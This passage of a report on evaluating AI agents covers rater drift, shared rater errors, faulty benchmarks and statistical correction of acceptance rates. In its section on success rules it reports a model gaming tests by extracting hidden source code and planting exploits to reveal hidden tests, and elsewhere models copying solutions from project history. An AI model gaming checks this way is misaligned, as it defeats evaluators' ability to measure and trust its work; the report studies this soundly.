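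The rise also appears when the same voter judges the same pair again, so a changing crowd can't fully explain it, although the study identifies voters by internet address, which is imperfect. People who joined later were also harsher from the start, with their first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. An evaluator therefore can't recover an old standard by hiring new raters, because they have been using better models too.

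Arena's voters write their own prompts, so a shift toward harder requests could also explain the rise. Chen and colleagues found the same rise after controlling for language, content and difficulty labels, and among easy English prompts. But the data contain no prompt text, so these controls could have missed a subtler change in what people asked for. An agent evaluation with fixed tasks would not have this problem.

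The drift was large enough to hide substantial progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period.

Nobody has measured the same thing among professionals who judge agents' work. METR warned in its maintainer study that open-source standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more code, but it did not say in which direction. Maintainers who repeatedly see the same flaw in agents' patches may start rejecting any patch that has it. They may also get used to the way agents write, or come to rely on an AI reviewer, and accept more patches. Either way, their acceptance rate for agents' patches in 2027 would not be comparable with the rate METR recorded.

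### One rule, three results

A standard can also depend on a single rule about what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

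| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's attempts are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral, because it left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

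The same choice affects an acceptance rate, though less dramatically, because the rate can't go above 100%. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40, its rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 60% when it counts as success, and 50% when the evaluator drops those tasks. For a client who needs working software, 40% is the right figure, because a program that passes by reading the answers is worthless. But 40% may underestimate what the agent could do if it had to work honestly, since it might have solved some of the 20 tasks without cheating. An evaluator who switched rules between an agent and its successor could report a large change even if the two were equally able.

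### Whether to fix the criteria in advance

The obvious remedy is to write the criteria down before anyone sees an output and forbid changes. Chapman University's *New Gradescope Feature* (2025) told instructors that they could now lock a rubric so that nobody alters it during grading. Gradescope's developers had previously promoted an evolving rubric. Locking holds every output to the same written rules and prevents evaluators from adjusting them, even unconsciously, to suit an agent they favour. The argument against locking is that evaluators learn from the work they judge but can't add what they learn to a locked rubric.

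*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent to add a column of totals to a sales sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums and no changes elsewhere. One agent enters a formula in each row. Another calculates the same totals and pastes them in as numbers. Both meet every criterion, but if the user later corrects a monthly sales figure, the pasted total will be wrong.

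With a locked rubric, every rater accepts the pasted numbers, so the verdicts are consistent but the user still gets a faulty spreadsheet. If raters follow their own judgment instead, their verdicts can depend on the order of review. Suppose a rater notices the fault at the 40th spreadsheet and rejects pasted totals from then on, after passing earlier spreadsheets that had them. If the rater reviewed all of one agent's outputs before starting on the next agent's, the second agent would look worse than the first for making the same mistake.

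When a rater's standard changes partway through, the evaluator can fix this by pausing, writing down the new criterion, and applying it to every output, including those already judged. This keeps what the rater learned and ensures that all the agents are judged by the same rule. It requires some extra judging, but only of outputs that the new criterion could affect. Publishing the results under both the original and revised criteria shows readers how much the revision changed them.

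Hasanbeig and colleagues provide some evidence that studying real attempts helps. They had an AI judge grade spreadsheet tasks using two sets of AI-written rubrics. The judge passed 42.6% of wrong outputs when using rubrics written from only the task and the original workbook, and 29.5% when using rubrics that the team's system had checked against an agent's attempt and revised where necessary. The difference can't be attributed to seeing attempts alone, because that system also used a more carefully designed prompt and information from the correct solution. Revising the rubrics after a single attempt made no difference to the grading.

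Attempts by three different models revealed faults in the rubrics that a single attempt had not revealed. AI reviewers audited 19 of the resulting revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One type of harmful revision changed the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made. Human raters could make the same error if every agent they see pastes its totals and they start to think that is normal.

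A proposed criterion therefore needs a reason connected to the work's intended use. The rule against pasted totals has such a reason, because the totals become wrong when the data change, but a preference for longer answers usually has none. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds and found that they treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged the separate criteria they had been given into a few overall impressions, which locking the rubric's wording would not have prevented.

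The two approaches work best in sequence. Raters first judge a trial batch from several agents and revise the criteria as they learn. The evaluator then fixes the criteria, has the raters judge a fresh batch, and publishes the rate from that batch. If an unforeseen failure still turns up, the evaluator again adds a criterion and has the raters re-judge.

### Re-rating old work

Fixed wording can't stop raters from expecting more as models improve. To measure that change, an evaluator can have them judge old outputs again. Suppose raters accepted 50% of an old model's work in March and accept 55% of a new model's in September. The new model seems to be 5 points better. But when the September raters also judge the old model's March outputs, they accept only 40%:

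apparent gain = 55 − 50 = 5 points

drift = 40 − 50 = −10 points

gain by the September standard = 55 − 40 = 15 points

The new model is 15 points better than the old one, but the published rates show a gain of only 5 points because the September raters applied a stricter standard. If those raters had accepted 60% of the old outputs, the new model would have been 5 points worse than the old one despite its higher published rate. With 100 outputs from each model on separate tasks, the margin of sampling error on the 15-point gain is about 14 points either way.

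Re-rating does not show which standard was right. If the raters have learned to spot pasted totals, 40% describes the old model's work better, and the March figure was too high. If they have only become used to better work, 50% may fairly describe what clients would have accepted in March. In both cases, the comparison between the models holds as long as the raters apply their September standard equally to old and new work.

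The evaluator should hide which outputs are old, because raters who know that an output comes from an older model may expect it to be worse and look harder for faults. To do this, the evaluator draws a random sample of the old outputs, including rejected ones, removes model names and dates, and shuffles them in with the new ones. The old outputs have to be the original files. Running the old model again would produce different work, and any change in its acceptance rate could then come from the work or from the raters. Ideally, raters get old outputs they have not judged before, so that they can't repeat a verdict they remember.

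Researchers in speech synthesis have done this on a large scale. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, ran a single listening test on recordings from 187 sources, most of them systems entered in recurring contests between 2008 and 2020. Within each contest, the new average scores correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or higher, but the scores typically moved by between 0.2 and 0.8 points on a five-point scale. As on Chatbot Arena, the order of the systems was far more stable than their individual scores.

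Part of that movement comes from which other systems are rated in the same test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) took good systems from this test and had listeners rate them again without the poor ones. Some systems' scores fell by up to about a full point, with the largest drops among those that were now near the bottom. An old agent's scores could fall in the same way when its outputs are rated alongside much better ones, which would exaggerate both the drift and the new agent's lead. Chen and colleagues found no sign that seeing a strong model made a voter's next verdict harsher, but a whole session of better work could have more effect than one example. Including the same mix of good and bad outputs from other agents in each round would make the old agent's scores easier to compare.

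## When raters agree and are still wrong

An evaluator can fix the criteria, shuffle the items and re-rate old work, and the verdicts may still be wrong. These steps help with reliability, but they can't establish validity, because agreement compares verdicts with each other and not with what they are supposed to measure. Two maintainers who both believe that a patch makes a program faster will agree about it whether or not the program speeds up.

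Agreement is good evidence of correctness only if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three raters misses the fault in 30% of faulty items. If each misses a random 30%, all three pass only 2.7% of the faulty items (0.3³). If they all miss the same 30%, because nothing they look at reveals the fault, all three pass 30%, and adding more raters of the same kind would not help. The panel would also look more reliable in the second case, since its members never disagree about a faulty item.

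Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind METR's maintainer study. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unfair problems from an earlier version. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems, or 59.4%. That share doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty, but it means at least 16% of the 500 problems were faulty after three experts had vetted each one.

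### How raters come to share an error

People who learned a subject in the same way tend to leave the same things unsaid. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One question asks for the lowest energy of a set of interacting spins and gives the interaction strength as 1, without specifying whether that number multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction involves two of them, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist who has always used one convention could easily miss the omission, and so could a colleague from the same group.

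Raters can also rely on the same clue. METR had told its maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. Maintainers who trust this may look less hard for bugs, and they would then all miss whatever the tests miss. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, for example, reviewers found the core function missing or wrong in one of four patches that had passed every test.

Knowing that an AI did the work could bias all the raters in the same direction. Shared suspicion of AI may be why projects merged changes to server configuration files less often when developers disclosed an agent's part, but those developers may also have submitted weaker work. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could show the same patches to two groups of maintainers, labelled as a person's work for one group and as an agent's for the other. None of the evaluations described so far did this. An evaluator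 would need about 370 independent verdicts under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect that moves acceptance from 34% to 44%. That is more than METR collected on agents' patches in its whole study. Hiding the author is easier than measuring the bias, though METR concedes that maintainers might recognise AI-written code by its typical mistakes and style.

Experts may also mark down an approach because it isn't the one they would have taken, a risk that Kirgis and colleagues accepted when they had researchers review agents' work on their own questions. Tests in coding benchmarks can turn such a preference into a rule. In 49 of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original developer had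 written a function called get_annotation for this, and the tests import it by name. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses a different one fails before the tests check what it does.

Finally, raters may lack the time or equipment to check. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance changes. Maintainers seem warier of claims about speed, yet 9 of the 30 merged speed fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. Reading the code more carefully might not have revealed this, because somebody had to run both versions on a suitable workload. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review, so often nobody may have looked at all.

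### One verdict, several properties

Readers can misunderstand a verdict even when raters agree on it and are right. In its March 2026 study, METR asked maintainers for their main reason whenever they refused a patch. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant that it damaged something unrelated. "Code quality" meant that the code was wordy or did not follow the project's standards.

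An acceptance rate counts all three alike, so it can stay almost the same even when the work changes a great deal. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and was rejected only for code quality. METR also used both kinds of verdict to estimate time horizons.

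| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon is about ten times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when measured by the tests, but the two are equal when measured by the maintainers' verdicts. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. But it also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which would shorten its horizon under the maintainers' verdicts. Someone who used those verdicts to measure whether GPT-5 can fix bugs would wrongly conclude that it was no better at this than a model from the year before.

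METR's August 2025 study recorded every fault in a patch instead of one main reason for rejecting it. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the original developers' tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged none of them mergeable as submitted.

The contrast between 38% and zero overstates what the study found. Only 4 of the 15 reviewed patches had passed the tests, so the like-for-like figures are 27% and zero. With only four patches, the true share of test-passing work that deserved merging could be as high as about half. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they had no human patches to judge alongside the agent's. The March study is the better guide to the size of the gap, but the earlier one includes a count of what was wrong with the patches.

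| Fault | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other code quality problems | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

Apart from core function, the faults were about as common in working patches as in broken ones. Every patch had at least three of the five faults. The 15 patches had 57 faults in total, and a form that allowed one reason per rejection would have recorded only 15 of them.

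One of the working patches added a function for cutting text without splitting emoji. It did the same as the human version in more code, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation, and METR estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes. It counts the same in the acceptance rate as a patch that doesn't work. METR estimated that the four working patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. By these rough estimates, the agent did a good part of the job, which an acceptance rate of zero doesn't show.

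The rate also depends on which requirements the evaluator includes in the bundle. In March 2026, METR gave its maintainers a waiver on new tests. The same waiver would have removed one fault from each of the four working patches of August 2025, but none would have become mergeable, because each would still have had at least two faults. On better work, such a waiver could change many verdicts.

A capability claim based only on whether patches were accepted therefore omits the reasons for rejection, which are needed to predict what the agent could do elsewhere. Suppose maintainers accept 40 of 100 patches from each of two agents. They reject 50 of the first agent's patches for bugs and 10 for style, and 10 of the second's for bugs and 50 for style. If a clean-up step removed the style faults, the first agent's rate could rise to 50% and the second's to 90%. The reasons for rejection also matter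 for safety. OpenAI considers coding benchmarks when it judges how dangerous a model might be, and a low acceptance rate caused by poor style would be falsely reassuring, because malicious code doesn't need good documentation to work.

Some evaluations check the properties separately. FrontierCode checks six: whether the patch solves the problem, breaks anything, passes the project's automatic checks, comes with meaningful tests, leaves unrelated code alone and is well written. A reader who sees all six results can ignore the ones that don't matter for a given use.

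In live projects, acceptance decisions can also reflect reasons unrelated to the work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found an observable failure by the agent in 126 of them, or 35.7%. Another 31.2% had other causes, and the reason for the rest was unclear. The study identified agent failures in 48% of the rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24% for Devin, so counting every rejection as a failure would treat Devin more unfairly than Codex.

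### When the human answer was wrong

Specialists' solutions can be wrong even for physics problems with a single numerical answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists who had solved them, and compared agents' answers with the specialists'. They initially thought GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer, which left Astra with 49 of 50 correct. The paper doesn't give the number of corrections, but each was worth two percentage points, so five uncorrected errors would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 88%.

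Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Across the six benchmarks, their auditors examined 308 apparent errors, most of them from runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. In 194 cases, the question or the reference answer was at fault. In 95, the grading software had rejected a correct answer, for example because the model wrote a fraction in an equivalent form. The model was wrong in the other 19. Even questions written by specialists were often faulty. The auditors found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which condensed matter physicists had built.

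After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise came from removing 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. Every attempt at those 86 questions had failed in a separate run. If the model had also scored zero on them in the original test, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The auditors were right to remove faulty questions, but they had looked for faults only where the model appeared to fail. If the model had given the same wrong answer as the reference, the question stayed in and counted as a success.

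An audit that starts from the model's apparent errors favors the model, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Answers marked correct can also be wrong, since a model and a specialist can take the same mistaken formula from the same paper. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their specialists used AI tools to work out the answers. A fair audit would therefore re-derive a random sample of the answers marked correct as well. Ansari and colleagues came closer to this on CMT-Benchmark, where they reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2%, so their conclusion that the benchmarks underrated the model doesn't depend on checking only its apparent errors.

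### Why automatic tests don't solve the problem

A test suite gives the same result nearly every time, so it is more reliable than any human rater. But people write the tests, and a fault in a test affects every solution in the same way. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice. An automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and engineers who reviewed the same tasks in groups of five found 249, or 34.1%.

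Some of the tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lax and passed incomplete work. The engineers called lax testing the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents called it the main fault in 4.1%.

The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 27 to 34% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 66 to 73 points of that score, so at least 8 to 14 points must have come from tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken. Models may have passed some of these because the tests were lax, and others by copying. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had found models taking the solution from a project's history. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI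 had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

Lu and colleagues look for both kinds of fault before they use a task. The task's author first plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the standard one. If the first passes or the second fails, the criteria need more work. This finds only the faults the author can think of, but unlike having three experts read the same problem, it tests the grader against work of known quality.

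### When the decision is the thing measured

The best defence of acceptance judgments is that acceptance is sometimes the very thing being measured. If the claim is that maintainers will merge an agent's patches, their decisions determine whether it is true. A maintainer who rejects the LOG_WARNING shortcut may know that the program prints the same text either way, but the code still doesn't go in, whatever the tests show. The same holds for a client who won't pay for a design because it looks dull. Habit, taste and distrust all affect what people use, and a test suite doesn't measure them.

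On this view, even suspicion of AI isn't always a bias that evaluators should remove. If they want to forecast how many agent patches open-source projects will merge next year, they should tell maintainers who wrote each patch, because maintainers will often know in practice. They should hide authorship when measuring patch quality, and they shouldn't use the results of one evaluation for the other purpose.

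The defence applies only when people actually merge or buy the work. METR's maintainers only said what they would do, and they turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, so stated decisions seem to predict real ones imperfectly. Raters for the Remote Labor Index were even further from a real decision, since they had to imagine what a "reasonable client" would accept.

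Agreement among raters is not enough when a claim concerns something that no decision can settle. If every referee accepts a proof with a gap, the gap is still there. The specialists in *TheoPhysEval* accepted their own solutions, and some of those were wrong. It is easy to confuse a claim about what raters would accept with a claim about what is correct, for example by restating "maintainers would merge 40% of the agent's patches" as "the agent solves 40% of the problems". The maintainers' decisions are enough to support the first claim, but the second needs evidence about the patches.

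### What happens after the yes

Some of that evidence arrives later, when developers revert or repair a bad change, other researchers fail to replicate a finding, or clients complain or ask for refunds. The records are best for code, and several studies have tracked what happened to merged patches.

*Who Finishes the Job?* looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. Among 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% were followed by a fix to the same files, but the study confirmed a repair of the original change in only 4.5%. Half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week. Over a shared period, the confirmed repair rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. This check also relies on judgment, and two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 cases when deciding whether a later change was a repair. The agent that wrote the original change also made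 69.6% of the confirmed repairs, so errors it can't recognise may well remain.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted reverts, where a project undoes a change entirely, within 90 days of 26,283 merges. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often as people's. Three other agents showed no clear difference from people. In the study of repairs, though, Codex's merges needed repair more often than Devin's (5.5% compared with 3.7%). The two studies used different samples and periods, which could explain the conflict. Projects may also repair changes they value and undo the ones they don't, in which case the two counts measure different things.

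A third check is how long the merged lines last before someone changes them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines through 215 projects and analysed them in 88 defensible ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works on its own, the result depended on whether they treated each line as separate evidence. When they did, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But one commit can change many lines at once. When they allowed for this by grouping lines from the same project, Devin's code was changed sooner in only 3 comparisons, no more than when they shuffled the labels. Long survival doesn't prove quality, because code that nobody uses also survives.

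These checks miss faults that nobody notices, so a speed fix that does nothing can stay in a program for years without anyone complaining. They also test only acceptances, because a rejected patch is never put into use. Qi and colleagues had to run rejected speed fixes themselves to learn that some of them worked.

None of the evaluations of research proposals and freelance projects described so far tracked what happened to the work after it was judged. Baig and colleagues could learn whether their researchers' preferences predict good research by having someone carry out a random selection of the proposals, including some that the researchers ranked low. That would cost far more than another round of ratings, but more ratings from the same ten people could not answer the question.

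## Correcting an acceptance rate for rater error

Raters accept some bad work and reject some good work, so an acceptance rate can differ from the share of work that deserved acceptance. An evaluator who knows how often raters make each mistake can calculate that share with a little algebra. Learning the error rates is harder, and for some work it is unclear whether "deserved acceptance" has a definite meaning.

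### From the observed rate to the true share

Every accepted item is either acceptable work that the raters recognised or unacceptable work that they passed by mistake. If "true" stands for the share of all the work that is acceptable, then

observed = true × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − true) × false acceptance

Solving for the true share gives

true = (observed − false acceptance) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

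Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the adjustment. In an agent evaluation, the patch corresponds to the patient and the maintainer to the test.

METR's maintainers accepted 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. If all those patches deserved acceptance, the false rejection rate is 32%. If the maintainers also never accept a bad patch, the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by 0.68. METR's adjustment is therefore the special case with no false acceptances, and it turns an observed 34% into 50%. But if maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the result is (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.32 − 0.10), or 41%. Out of 100 patches, the verdicts would then divide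 like this:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Raters reject | 13 | 53 | 66 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The correction recovers the bottom row, but it can't identify which 6 of the 34 accepted patches are bad.

With these error rates, the raw acceptance rate is correct only when 24% of an agent's patches are acceptable. It is too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones. Raters accept 13% of patches when 5% are acceptable, and 51% when 70% are acceptable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same change from overestimate to underestimate for automated judges. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the change comes when 75% of the answers are right.

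METR planted no faulty patches, so nobody knows its maintainers' false acceptance rate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues suspect that such missing information is the main reason epidemiologists seldom use the correction. They suggest trying a range of plausible values instead, which is wide here given a false rejection rate of 32% and an observed acceptance rate of 34%.

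| False acceptance rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 11% |

The false acceptance rate cannot be above 34% here, because raters would then have accepted more than 34% of the work even if all of it were bad.

In METR's actual study, the error would be smaller, because maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests. For the average model, about 58 in 100 patches passed, and maintainers accepted 23 of those. If they wrongly accepted 10% of the bad patches among the 58, the corrected figure is (23 − 5.8) / 0.58, or about 30 in 100, instead of METR's 33. The gap between the tests and the maintainers would grow from 24 points to about 28, so ignoring false acceptances made METR's conclusion more cautious.

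The control items can also bias the corrected rate. Suppose a tenth of the human patches no longer meet their project's standard, and maintainers accept a tenth of those. To accept 68% overall, they must have accepted 74% of the good patches, so the corrected rate falls from 41% to 37%. Planted faults that are too obvious cause a larger error. If raters pass 10% of planted faults but 25% of the subtler faults that agents make, the true share is 21%, about half the 41% that the evaluator would report.

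### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction divides one estimate by another, so uncertainty in either affects the result. METR's 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the corrected rate of 50% could be anywhere from about 43 to 63%. If the false acceptance rate is exactly 10%, the corrected rate is 41%, and the same uncertainty gives a range of 34 to 55%.

Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for combining all the sources of sampling error:

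variance = [o(1 − o)/n + t²r(1 − r)/m + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/k] / (1 − r − a)²

Here o is the observed rate on n items and t is the corrected rate. The false rejection rate r is measured on m good control items, and the false acceptance rate a on k bad ones. Suppose the 34% comes from 95 tasks, as many as METR used, and the 10% from 50 planted faults. The corrected rate is then 41%, with a margin of about 21 points either way. The margin for the raw rate is 10 points. If the evaluator had unlimited tasks but no more control items, the margin for the corrected rate would still be about 13 points.

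The problem is worse when acceptances are rare. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had missed 6% of infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected share is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to about 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 people. The same problem arises for an agent with a 5% acceptance rate, because a few wrongly accepted items could account for most of its successes. Re-examining every acceptance, as Mazeika and colleagues did for freelance projects, is better in this case than estimating a false acceptance rate from a few dozen controls.

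Researchers have begun using the correction for automated judges, with mixed results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Its classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labelled sample, and the study's intervals accounted for the uncertainty in both figures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating one of its error rates on a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative corrected rate means that the error rates can't be right for those data.

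In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge screened conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions for customers. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. Correction cannot help there, because the formula returns zero or less when a judge flags nothing. Where the judge flagged some defects, the paper estimates the true number at three to six times the number flagged. It calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration because the detection rate it used was for patterns of defects, while the formula needs a rate for single turns of conversation. Nobody had measured the judge's false-alarm rate either.

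Lee and colleagues tested the correction more thoroughly. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, the interval around a judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time. They then estimated how often voters on Chatbot Arena preferred each of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias, but the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

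They also found that, for all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge and average the human labels directly. By their formula, a judge that errs equally often on good and bad work must be right more than 85% of the time before calibrating it works better than using the labels alone. The same reasoning applies to human raters. If experts must study each control item for days to decide whether it is acceptable, they might learn more by studying a random sample of the agent's work. This objection does not apply to planted faults, because the evaluator already knows that they are faults.

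### When errors distort a comparison

Evaluators often care less about one agent's rate than about which of two agents is better. If raters make the same errors on both agents' work, the formula gives

observed gap = true gap × (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

If raters reject 32% of acceptable work and accept 10% of unacceptable work, the multiplier is 0.58. When 50% of one agent's work and 70% of another's is acceptable, raters accept 39% and 50.6%, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 11.6. The better agent still has the higher acceptance rate, as long as raters accept good work more often than bad. Correcting the rates restores the gap to 20 points but widens its margin of error by at least the same factor, so the correction can't make an inconclusive comparison conclusive.

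When raters' error rates differ between agents, the ranking can reverse. Suppose "acceptable" means that a patch works, and raters like the way agent B writes, so they reject only 10% of its working patches, compared with 32% of agent A's.

| Per 100 patches | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable patches | 50 | 40 |
| Acceptable patches that raters accept | 34 | 36 |
| Unacceptable patches that raters accept | 5 | 6 |
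| Acceptance rate | 39% | 42% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 55% |

Agent A does acceptable work more often than B, but B has the higher acceptance rate. If an evaluator measured rater error only on A's work and used it to correct both agents' rates, B's false lead would grow from three points to five. More tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the same pattern in medicine, where equal error rates in both groups shrink the measured difference and unequal ones can bias it in either direction.

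Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. Mistral Large judged their reasoning with the final answer removed, and Fiedler compared its verdicts with the answer key. Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. In the calibration sample, it had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may be fair, since the judge was assessing the reasoning and a model can reach the right letter by a bad argument. Even then, the judge's pass rate would be a poor measure of how often each model was right.

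Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval for the difference then ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. The interval was this wide because the judge accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers that the denominator of the correction was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error.

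Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference. This method starts with the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of each model's own work, then adjusts it if the judge rates the unlabelled work higher or lower than the sample. It put Gemma ahead, although by about 14 points instead of 5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found such methods more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the labelled sample contains a different share of good work from the test. This is usually the case with control items, since evaluators choose how many good and bad ones to include. Prediction-powered inference is better suited to a random sample of each agent's own output, checked by experts.

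Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model and reporting the difference. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly tied, the measured difference in denominators could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a nine-point lead. For human raters, the equivalent check would use control items made from each agent's patches, some verified as sound and others with a planted fault.

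### Estimating errors without known answers

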